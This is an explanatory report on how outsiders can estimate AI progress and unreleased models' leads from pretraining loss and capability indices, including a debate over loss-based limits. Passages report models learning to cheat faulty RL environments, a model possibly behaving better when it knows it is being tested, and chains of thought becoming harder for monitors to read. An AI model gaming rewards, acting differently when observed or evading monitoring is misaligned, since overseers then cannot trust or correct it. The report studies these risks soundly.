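Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one, measured only by how fast models improve. According to Zinner, the policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing or expecting such a pace.

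On November 6, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is open to doubt because METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained without much help from AI. If that earlier pace was 18 points a year, for example, the recent pace of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

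The company changed its position within about two weeks, in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. The amended filing also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about the direction of the company's research.

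Basing a safety rule on a forecast makes sense, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. To convert a score gap into months of future progress, outsiders still have to guess the pace.

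## OpenAI's pretraining loss and its internal model, November 2026

METR's estimates for Anthropic depend on how an index spaces the strongest models. Pretraining loss avoids that problem because measuring it requires a body of text, not benchmarks. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 public models and one unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that labs should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

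### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

Suppose the model gave the next three tokens in a line of code probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 2.15. This is about the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0.

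Log-perplexity is an average per token, so small differences add up over a longer text. OpenAI's unreleased model has a log-perplexity 0.029 lower than that of the company's best public model. Over 100 tokens, the unreleased model would typically give the actual text about 18 times the probability that the public model does.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, explains why. A model can do well on text that resembles its training data by memorizing, and the staff knew that their internal code was not publicly available. They joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

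The log-perplexities below come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report that lists every point on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI didn't say which logarithm it used, so the perplexities are calculated assuming it was the natural logarithm, as in the news report.

| Date on chart | Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
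| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 |
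| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Log-perplexity fell by 0.025 in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 in the next 11 months. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception to the slow early progress, and OpenAI released nothing with a lower loss for a year afterwards.

Pachocki expects pretraining loss to remain informative as new benchmarks replace old ones. According to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki wrote that breakthroughs on open mathematical problems began to come one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In the same post, Pachocki predicted further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not say what they would be.

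### Sixteen months or two

Cotra and Denain, together with Tom Cunningham, fitted a line with one bend to the 13 public models and left out the unreleased one. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model can be converted into months at either pace:

gap = 0.761 − 0.732 = 0.029

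at the old pace: 12 × 0.029 / 0.022 = 15.8 months

at the new pace: 12 × 0.029 / 0.156 = 2.2 months

Each 0.01 is worth 5.5 months at the old pace and 0.8 months at the new one. The choice of pace therefore matters much more than it does for the ECI, where the plausible rates are 14 and 16.6 points a year. Other periods give other answers:

| Period used to measure the pace | Fall per year | The 0.029 gap in months |
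|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | 0.009 | 38 |
| Before February 2026 (METR's fit) | 0.022 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.048 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| Since February 2026 (METR's fit) | 0.156 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 0.27 | 1.3 |

The recent pace is the natural choice for estimating how long OpenAI itself now needs to make this much progress, and it gives about two months. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to METR's steeper line, which would reach 0.732 around the end of January 2027.

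A two-month lead may be no more than OpenAI's normal release delay. GPT-6.2 Astra is labeled on the chart as having solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced its result on one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, on September 8. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses that the model behind the result was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. If so, OpenAI had reached a pretraining loss of 0.761 at least two months before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the unreleased model's lead would be about normal for OpenAI's next model.

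OpenAI also chose which unreleased model to put on the chart. The company may have other models with a lower loss, or with the same loss and better post-training.

### Will the new pace last?

gw offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its problems solved, OpenAI could apply the accumulated research and then use spare computing power for one or more larger training runs. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the default explanation that any other would have to beat.

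In a footnote, Pachocki similarly attributed most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power and only part of it to automation, though he acknowledged that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. According to another OpenAI report cited by 日本時事新聞, people came up with every idea that the pretraining staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra, but some of the staff developed their ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex.

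If gw is right, part of the steep fall in loss came from a backlog that OpenAI can use only once. At the average pace since GPT-3.5, which spreads the gains of 2026 over the years of work behind them, the unreleased model is seven months ahead. That figure is probably a better guide to how long a rival without such a backlog would need to catch up. The unreleased model shows that loss was still falling in November, but a series of larger runs could produce one more good model and then end.

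The pace also determines how soon OpenAI will reach the range that Pachocki singled out. He wants the leading labs to agree on how to evaluate models in that range, scrutinize safety arguments and disclose results before anyone first uses one. The unreleased model's loss is 0.032 above the top of the range. OpenAI would reach the range by early February 2027 at the recent pace, but not until spring 2028 at the old one.

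### Objections to the test

Some faults in the test would change the pace, others would change the gap, and a fault that affected every model equally might change neither.

One concern Mowshowitz describes is that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-5.2's log-perplexity of 0.888 would be equivalent to 0.844 on the old scale. Log-perplexity would then have fallen by 0.142 since GPT-3.5 instead of 0.098, so the old pace would be about 45% faster and the bend in 2026 less sharp.

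The gap between the two newest models is unaffected if they share a tokenizer. Otherwise, a tokenizer that split the code into 4% more tokens would account for the whole 0.029 difference in loss. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the loss per character.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objected to testing only on code. Labs now emphasize code more in training, he argued, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on text in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov responds by measuring the loss of open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. Losses on the three were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used.

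This is reassuring but doesn't fully resolve Ord's concern. OpenAI used a single dataset from one company, whereas each of Ivanov's collections combined three datasets, and the correlations between single datasets were not always as strong. A lab could also have shifted its training toward code in 2026 more sharply than the developers of the open-weight models did.

Ord also worried that the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises all the scores. Subtracting one score from another removes much of this noise, but it would not remove a bias toward particular models. For example, if OpenAI had begun to train its models on other parts of its codebase, the held-out code would have become easier to predict even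 though no model had seen it.

Loss also cannot fall below a certain limit, because no model can predict every choice a programmer makes. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes in his post. Nobody knows where the limit is, and a small improvement near it could represent a large advance. The unreleased model's 0.029 reduction in loss would be 11% of GPT-6.2 Astra's avoidable error if the limit were 0.50, and 26% if it were 0.65.

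### What pretraining loss leaves out

The most serious limitation is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by only 0.020 in loss on OpenAI's chart, but by about 25 points on the ECI. GPT-4.5 predicted the code better than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was a much stronger model. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the extra size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

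The unreleased model's advantage over GPT-6.2 Astra is larger on this measure than GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4, but this does not imply a bigger step in ability.

Earlier research gave more reason to treat loss as a measure of ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and found that those with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on other tasks. But those models shared a tokenizer and a collection of text, and were compared straight after pretraining. The labs' finished models use different tokenizers and text, and differ most in their later training.

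Ivanov estimated how much that later training adds, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model (the model before later training) and corrected it for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict the finished model's ECI from this loss and the release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90).

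According to the formula, models with the same loss gained 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The open-weight frontier as a whole gained 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) would have continued even if pretraining loss had stopped falling. Ivanov therefore estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

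Ivanov acknowledges that this may not apply to OpenAI. The GPT-4 to GPT-5 comparison suggests that training after pretraining contributed much more than half of OpenAI's progress in those years, but the sharp fall in loss suggests that pretraining has contributed more since then.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast as before, while Epoch's estimate of the frontier ECI trend rose only from 14 to 16.6 points a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR researchers published on December 5. They suggest that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as when they work through a problem at length. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts one token at a time, so a model could improve greatly at that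 without improving as much at long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports.

### Guessing the unreleased model's ECI

An outsider who knows only a hidden model's loss can estimate its ECI by comparing that loss with the loss of a public model from the same lab. To do this, they need to know how many ECI points each 0.01 difference in loss corresponds to. Ivanov's post doesn't give that figure, but they can roughly calculate it from OpenAI's public models.

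OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 10.4 points between GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, while its log-perplexity fell by 0.088. If later training added points at Ivanov's rate, it contributed about 3.5 of the 10.4, and the fall in log-perplexity contributed about 7. Attributing the whole gain to the fall in log-perplexity gives an upper estimate of its effect.

| Assumption | ECI points per 0.01 | Unreleased model's lead | Months at 16.6 points a year |
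|---|---|---|---|
| Later training added 6.9 points a year | 0.8 | 2.3 points | 1.7 |
| Lower loss produced the whole gain | 1.2 | 3.4 points | 2.5 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, so the unreleased model would score about 176 or 177 if OpenAI gave it equally good later training. These leads are close to the 2.2 months from METR's recent trend, but that is partly because both calculations rely on OpenAI's progress since February.

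The 15.8 months from the old pace would be worth about 18 index points at 14 points a year, for a score of 192. That score is far too high, because the calculation attributes to pretraining the gains OpenAI made from reasoning and other later training while its loss hardly moved.

Even the estimate of two or three points is uncertain. If the scores of Ivanov's 19 models had a standard deviation of eight points, the formula's R² of 0.90 would mean a typical error of 2.5 points, as large as the estimated lead. Comparing two models from the same lab should reduce the error, since they probably have similar later training. The 16.6-point trend and the OpenAI scores also come from different versions of the index.

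Timing adds to the uncertainty. If OpenAI spent another three months on later training and the unreleased model improved at Ivanov's rate, it would gain 1.7 more points with no change in its pretraining loss. But if OpenAI had only just finished pretraining, the model might not yet be as useful as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Models with equal pretraining loss can also differ in ability, so an outsider who compares only loss could miss a lead. Ivanov estimates that an unreleased model with GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and a year's worth of improvements in post-training would score 6.9 points higher than Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lead of five months at the index's recent rate of growth.

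A lab could also make its loss look worse than the model's ability warrants. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens zero probability, making its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Nobody has accused OpenAI of doing this. The risk would be greater if regulators imposed limits based on loss.

Loss is also a poor way to compare labs. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, but two labs' losses are comparable only if both labs test their models on the same text and correct for their tokenizers. Outsiders can use OpenAI's chart to estimate how far the unreleased model is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but not whether it is ahead of any model at Anthropic or Google.

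## Anthropic's three unreleased models, December 2026

On December 4, 2026, twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, Anthropic replied with its own. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, charted the pretraining loss and AECI scores of Claude models going back to 2023. Three of the points are for unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. Outsiders therefore have both a loss and an index score for each of these models, which they lacked in the earlier cases.

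### The values on the chart

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these values for the newest models:

| Model | Public release, or date of internal model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
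| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Rounding could change the gap between two AECI scores by at most 0.1 points, or a day or two of progress. The larger errors are in the scores themselves, which were reported without error ranges. 机器之心 does not identify the benchmarks behind them. Kaplan described the model with the lowest loss as the most capable one Anthropic has deployed internally. Staff could therefore use the November model, but Anthropic may still have been training it.

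The model underlying Fable 5.2 has two index scores that differ by 2.3 points. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, but a commenter in the LessWrong thread started by Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noticed that Anthropic's system card gave Claude Mythos 5.2 a score of 177.12. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable's stricter safeguards don't explain its higher score, since they might lower its results on some tests but would not raise them. The commenter suggests that Anthropic weighted the benchmarks differently. The settings may also have changed, since the December chart shows each Claude model in its best internal configuration. Subtracting the system card's figure from 186.3 would give a lead of 9.2 points instead of 6.9.

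The dates are also uncertain. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.1 to August and, in one passage, Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released them in September and November. These may be mistakes, or the chart may show some models at the date staff began using them.

### The November model's lead in months

The November model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model. Converting that lead into months requires a pace of progress, and the chart provides several. Claude Sonnet models rose 10.5 points in the eight months from version 3.5 to 3.7, well before the speed-up. Fable models rose 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, and the internal models rose 10.5 points in about three months. METR's chart of AECI scores since October 2025 implies a pace of about 29 points a year.

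The last column below allows for an error of three points either way in each index score, like Epoch's 90% intervals for some of the strongest models. If the two errors are independent, the gap would be between 2.7 and 11.1 points.

| Pace used | Points a year | Lead in months | 90% range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 5.3 | 2.1 to 8.5 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 23 | 3.6 | 1.4 to 5.8 |
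| METR's chart since October 2025 | 29 | 2.9 | 1.1 to 4.6 |
| Internal models, August to November | 42 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

The two middle rows are the best guide to how long Anthropic itself now needs to make this much progress. The first row describes an earlier period, and the last row is based on three models whose exact dates are unknown. If the August model dates from the start of the month and the November model from the end, the estimated internal pace falls from 42 points a year to about 32.

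The best estimate is therefore three to three and a half months, though anything from one to six is plausible. The same commenter got 3.5 months by assuming two points a month. The errors in the two scores are probably partly shared, which would narrow the range, but uncertainty about the pace would widen it.

Lifland noted that the gap was about as large as the one between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Another reader calculated that, at the same pace of improvement, a hypothetical Opus 5.6 would have scored 185 in mid-November. The unreleased model scored only 1.3 points higher.

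### How much of the lead is ordinary delay?

Fable 5.2 was also internal before its release on November 9, and METR had observed an early version almost seven weeks earlier. Part of the November model's lead is therefore the delay that any new Claude model goes through before release.

The internal models' scores give an estimate of that delay without relying on a trend. Anthropic had a model at 175.8 in August and another at 181.8 in September, so its internal frontier passed Fable 5.2's score of 179.4 at some point between the two. If progress was steady, this happened between about August 19 and September 18, depending on the exact dates of the two models. Customers got a model of that strength seven to twelve weeks later.

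Subtracting seven weeks from the estimates of 2.9 and 3.6 months leaves 1.3 to 2.0 months, and subtracting twelve weeks leaves less than one month. The November model therefore looks at most a couple of months ahead of what Anthropic's usual delay would produce, and because the index is noisy, it may not be ahead of schedule at all.

This correction matters for judging whether Anthropic has had an unusual breakthrough. The full gap of 6.9 points is still the right figure for assessing the risk from what staff can do with the model today, because the correction doesn't change how capable the model is.

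### The same estimate from pretraining loss

The November model's loss is 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's. That converts into months in the same way:

| Period used to measure the pace | Fall in loss per year | The 0.012 gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2023 to February 2025) | 0.018 | 8.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview (February 2025 to April 2026) | 0.025 | 5.8 |
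| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 (June to November 2026) | 0.031 | 4.6 |
| Internal models (August to November 2026) | 0.052 | 2.8 |

Rounding matters more here because the differences are so small. The losses are given to three decimal places, so the figure in the third row could be anywhere from about four to five and a half months.

The estimates from loss are longer than those from the AECI over the same periods, at 4.6 months against 3.6 for the Fable models and 2.8 against 2.0 for the internal ones. This is probably because the public models gained more from training after pretraining. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. The November model's lead looks long when its loss is compared with that small fall.

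The November model may also have more to gain from later training. The August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. If later training added 3.6 points to the November model, it would reach about 190, and its lead over Fable 5.2 would grow to 10.5 points. Nothing Anthropic has published shows whether this will happen.

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two labs' loss curves are comparable. Anthropic's curve bends much less than OpenAI's. The loss of Anthropic's public models fell about 1.8 times as fast between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 as it did up to early 2025, or 2.4 times as fast if the recent period runs from Mythos Preview to the November model. For OpenAI, Cotra and Denain found a ratio of about seven. The choice of pace therefore changes the estimate for Anthropic by a factor of about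 three, but could change OpenAI's from two months to sixteen.

### What happened to the August and September models

The August model was clearly ahead of the public Claude models of its time. It led Fable 5 by 5.9 points, or 2.4 months at 29 points a year. The comparison is with Fable 5 because Fable 5.1 came out the following month (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026).

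That lead lasted two months at most. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, scored 1.6 points higher than the August model. But its loss was also higher, at 0.243 against 0.238, so anyone tracking only loss would have thought the August model was still ahead. No public model matched the August model's loss until Fable 5.2 in November.

In September, the next internal model was 4.4 points above Opus 5.5, or 1.8 months ahead at the same pace. By December 4, nine to thirteen weeks later, no public model had passed it on the AECI. Fable 5.2 was still 2.4 points below it, a gap small enough that the two could be equally capable.

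Public Claude models gained 1.9 points a month from June to November. At that pace, a public model would pass the September model in mid-December and the November model near the end of February 2027. Public scores rise in jumps, when Anthropic releases a model, so the actual dates could easily be a month or more off.

Nearly all of these comparisons are between Claude models. On Anthropic's chart, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, almost ten points below the November model. But Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own in their best internal configurations, which exaggerates the difference. Anthropic also had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model, so the chart can't show which lab's unreleased model is stronger.

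### Why the gap cannot be added to Epoch's score

Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Fable 5.2 on Epoch's public index. Adding Anthropic's gap of 6.9 points would give the November model an ECI of about 181, though this estimate may not be reliable. One commenter in Lifland's thread did the same calculation from a score of 173 and got about 180.

The addition assumes that a point is the same size on both indices. Even if Anthropic uses the same two reference models as Epoch, different tests can space the other models differently. Recent releases show how large the differences are:

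| Models compared | Gap on the AECI | Gap on Epoch's ECI | ECI points per AECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 4.8 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | 2.0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra to Fable 5.2 | 3.0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Epoch published these scores at different times between September and November, so some of the variation is noise. Even so, the first ratio would put the November model at 179 and the second at about 185.

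In the spring, Opus 4.6 scored almost three points lower on the AECI than on Epoch's index, but in December, recent Claude models scored five to nine points higher on the AECI. Anthropic may have changed its tests or its scaling, which is another reason not to subtract a spring AECI score from a December one.

A better approach is to fit a line through models scored on both indices, as *How good is Mythos?* did for Mythos Preview. A line through Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 puts the November model at about 180. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130 on both, lowers the estimate to 177. The simple addition gave nearly the same answer as the first line, partly by luck. Both lines extend seven AECI points beyond the strongest model used to fit them.

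The commenter compared the estimate of 180 with 183, the score at which AI would automate coding according to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, and concluded that Anthropic would reach that threshold within one or two months. An error of a few points in the estimate could change this conclusion. Anthropic's model is six points short of the threshold if its true score is 177, and already past it if the score is 185.

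Results on Epoch's own benchmarks would give a better estimate of the gap between the November model and Fable 5.2 than any conversion. Anthropic could run both models with the same settings on tests that Epoch chose in advance, and publish every score. Epoch could then calculate the gap and its uncertainty directly. Anthropic would not need to reveal its private tests or how it built the November model.

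### Where loss and capability separate

Kaplan's main evidence that loss is an incomplete measure is that models with nearly equal losses had very different abilities. The model listed here as Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the October 2024 update of 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's measure) | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
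| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 (OpenAI's measure) | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models gained more than ten points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 is an even clearer case, because it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

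According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on what a model can do. A low loss suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may still be capable if reinforcement learning has added a great deal to its abilities.

All of these examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when labs were starting to train models to reason. A model with that training was bound to beat one without it at the same loss. Loss and AECI were much more closely related among the seven Claude models of 2026 in the first table. A straight line based on loss alone explains about 90% of the variation in their AECI scores, with a typical error of about two points. Both measures improved over the same five months, so some of that correlation would appear even if loss had little effect on ability.

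Loss is more useful for estimating one new Claude model's lead over another than Kaplan's examples suggest. The examples are stronger evidence against treating loss as a limit on capability. A lab that could not lower its loss would look for other ways to improve its models, and the close relationship between loss and capability in 2026 might no longer hold.

Training compute appears to be a worse guide than either. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed on the same day that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including models that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, and often far fewer. Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 for Mythos Preview now looks too high, unless that model was an exception. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run, because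 better algorithms now contribute so much.

The disclosure also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10^25. An outsider who judged an unreleased model's strength by the size of its training run could badly underestimate it.

### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

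Pachocki had proposed that labs agree not to go below a certain loss until they understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan agreed with the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and called loss an excellent research tool. But his first objection to basing a limit on loss was that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

His second objection is that labs could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how quickly the model's learning slows at the end of pretraining, train it on an additional objective besides predicting the next token, or allow a mismatch between the format of the training text and that of the test. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model. Customers and staff don't use a model for its pretraining loss, so nobody would complain. To lower its ECI, however, a lab would have to make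 its product worse or lie about the results.

That contrast is convincing for models a lab intends to sell, but less so for unreleased ones, which have no customers to disappoint. A lab could submit a version with a small reasoning budget to the official test and let its researchers use a larger budget. An auditor who could see how staff run the model would probably catch this, but an outsider reading a published score would not.

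Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment accidentally rewards cheating, intense training can teach the model to pursue a high score by any means. Anthropic has linked some recent misbehaviour by its models to faulty environments.

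In support, Kaplan published results for four models that went through the same later training. Anthropic's automated audits gave each one a score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which fits the idea that such models learn the intended lesson from alignment training more easily. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when observed. Results from four models at one lab can't show what would happen if a lab used much more reinforcement learning to make up for weaker pretraining, which is the case that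 worries Kaplan.

Lower loss carries an opposing risk, because it may make models harder to monitor. Labs monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing their reasoning down. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. A limit on loss might slow this trend. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but expects monitoring models to improve too, and considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger.

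### Several measures and an outside evaluator

Kaplan proposes that labs keep loss as an early warning and also track general capability after all training is complete, using an index such as the ECI. Labs would also test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are in it.

Outside evaluators embedded in the labs would check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving these evaluators access similar to an employee's and letting them test models before release. Kaplan connects this arrangement to Amodei's idea of a waiting period before a lab uses a new model for research, since the evaluators would need that time. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

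In late November, Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its loss and complained that the company preferred capability tests without naming a specific one. Kaplan published the loss and named a test in his post. Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education group DAIR.AI, welcomed the figures as more useful than vague reports about benchmarks that labs can game, but repeated the warning that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Others asked Google to publish its curve next.

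Lorica would shift attention further from model scores. He plans to watch how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Both are on Kaplan's list, but neither has an agreed unit like the ECI's points. For instance, Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work in August depends on the company's own definition of leading.

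Two days before Kaplan's post, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had examined a simple version of OpenAI's idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and found many of the same faults. They thought existing pretrained models might already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worried about an overhang, in which labs would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and could make very fast progress once the limit ended.

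They nevertheless supported the limit, provided a reasonable third party enforced it. They thought that leaving out later training made the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that labs could amend a first standard as people found ways around it. They also thought a temporary delay could be worthwhile even if progress was faster afterwards. Kaplan disagrees and expects a limit on pretraining alone to make the later training riskier. Who is right depends on how dangerous heavy reinforcement learning turns out to be, and the four audit scores are thin evidence on that.

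Neither company's chart allows comparisons between labs. Larsen and colleagues also thought a third party could fairly easily make such comparisons by building a shared dataset and measuring every frontier model's loss on it. An evaluator already working inside both companies could do this for the November models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and run both models on the same capability tests. Neither company has announced such a comparison.
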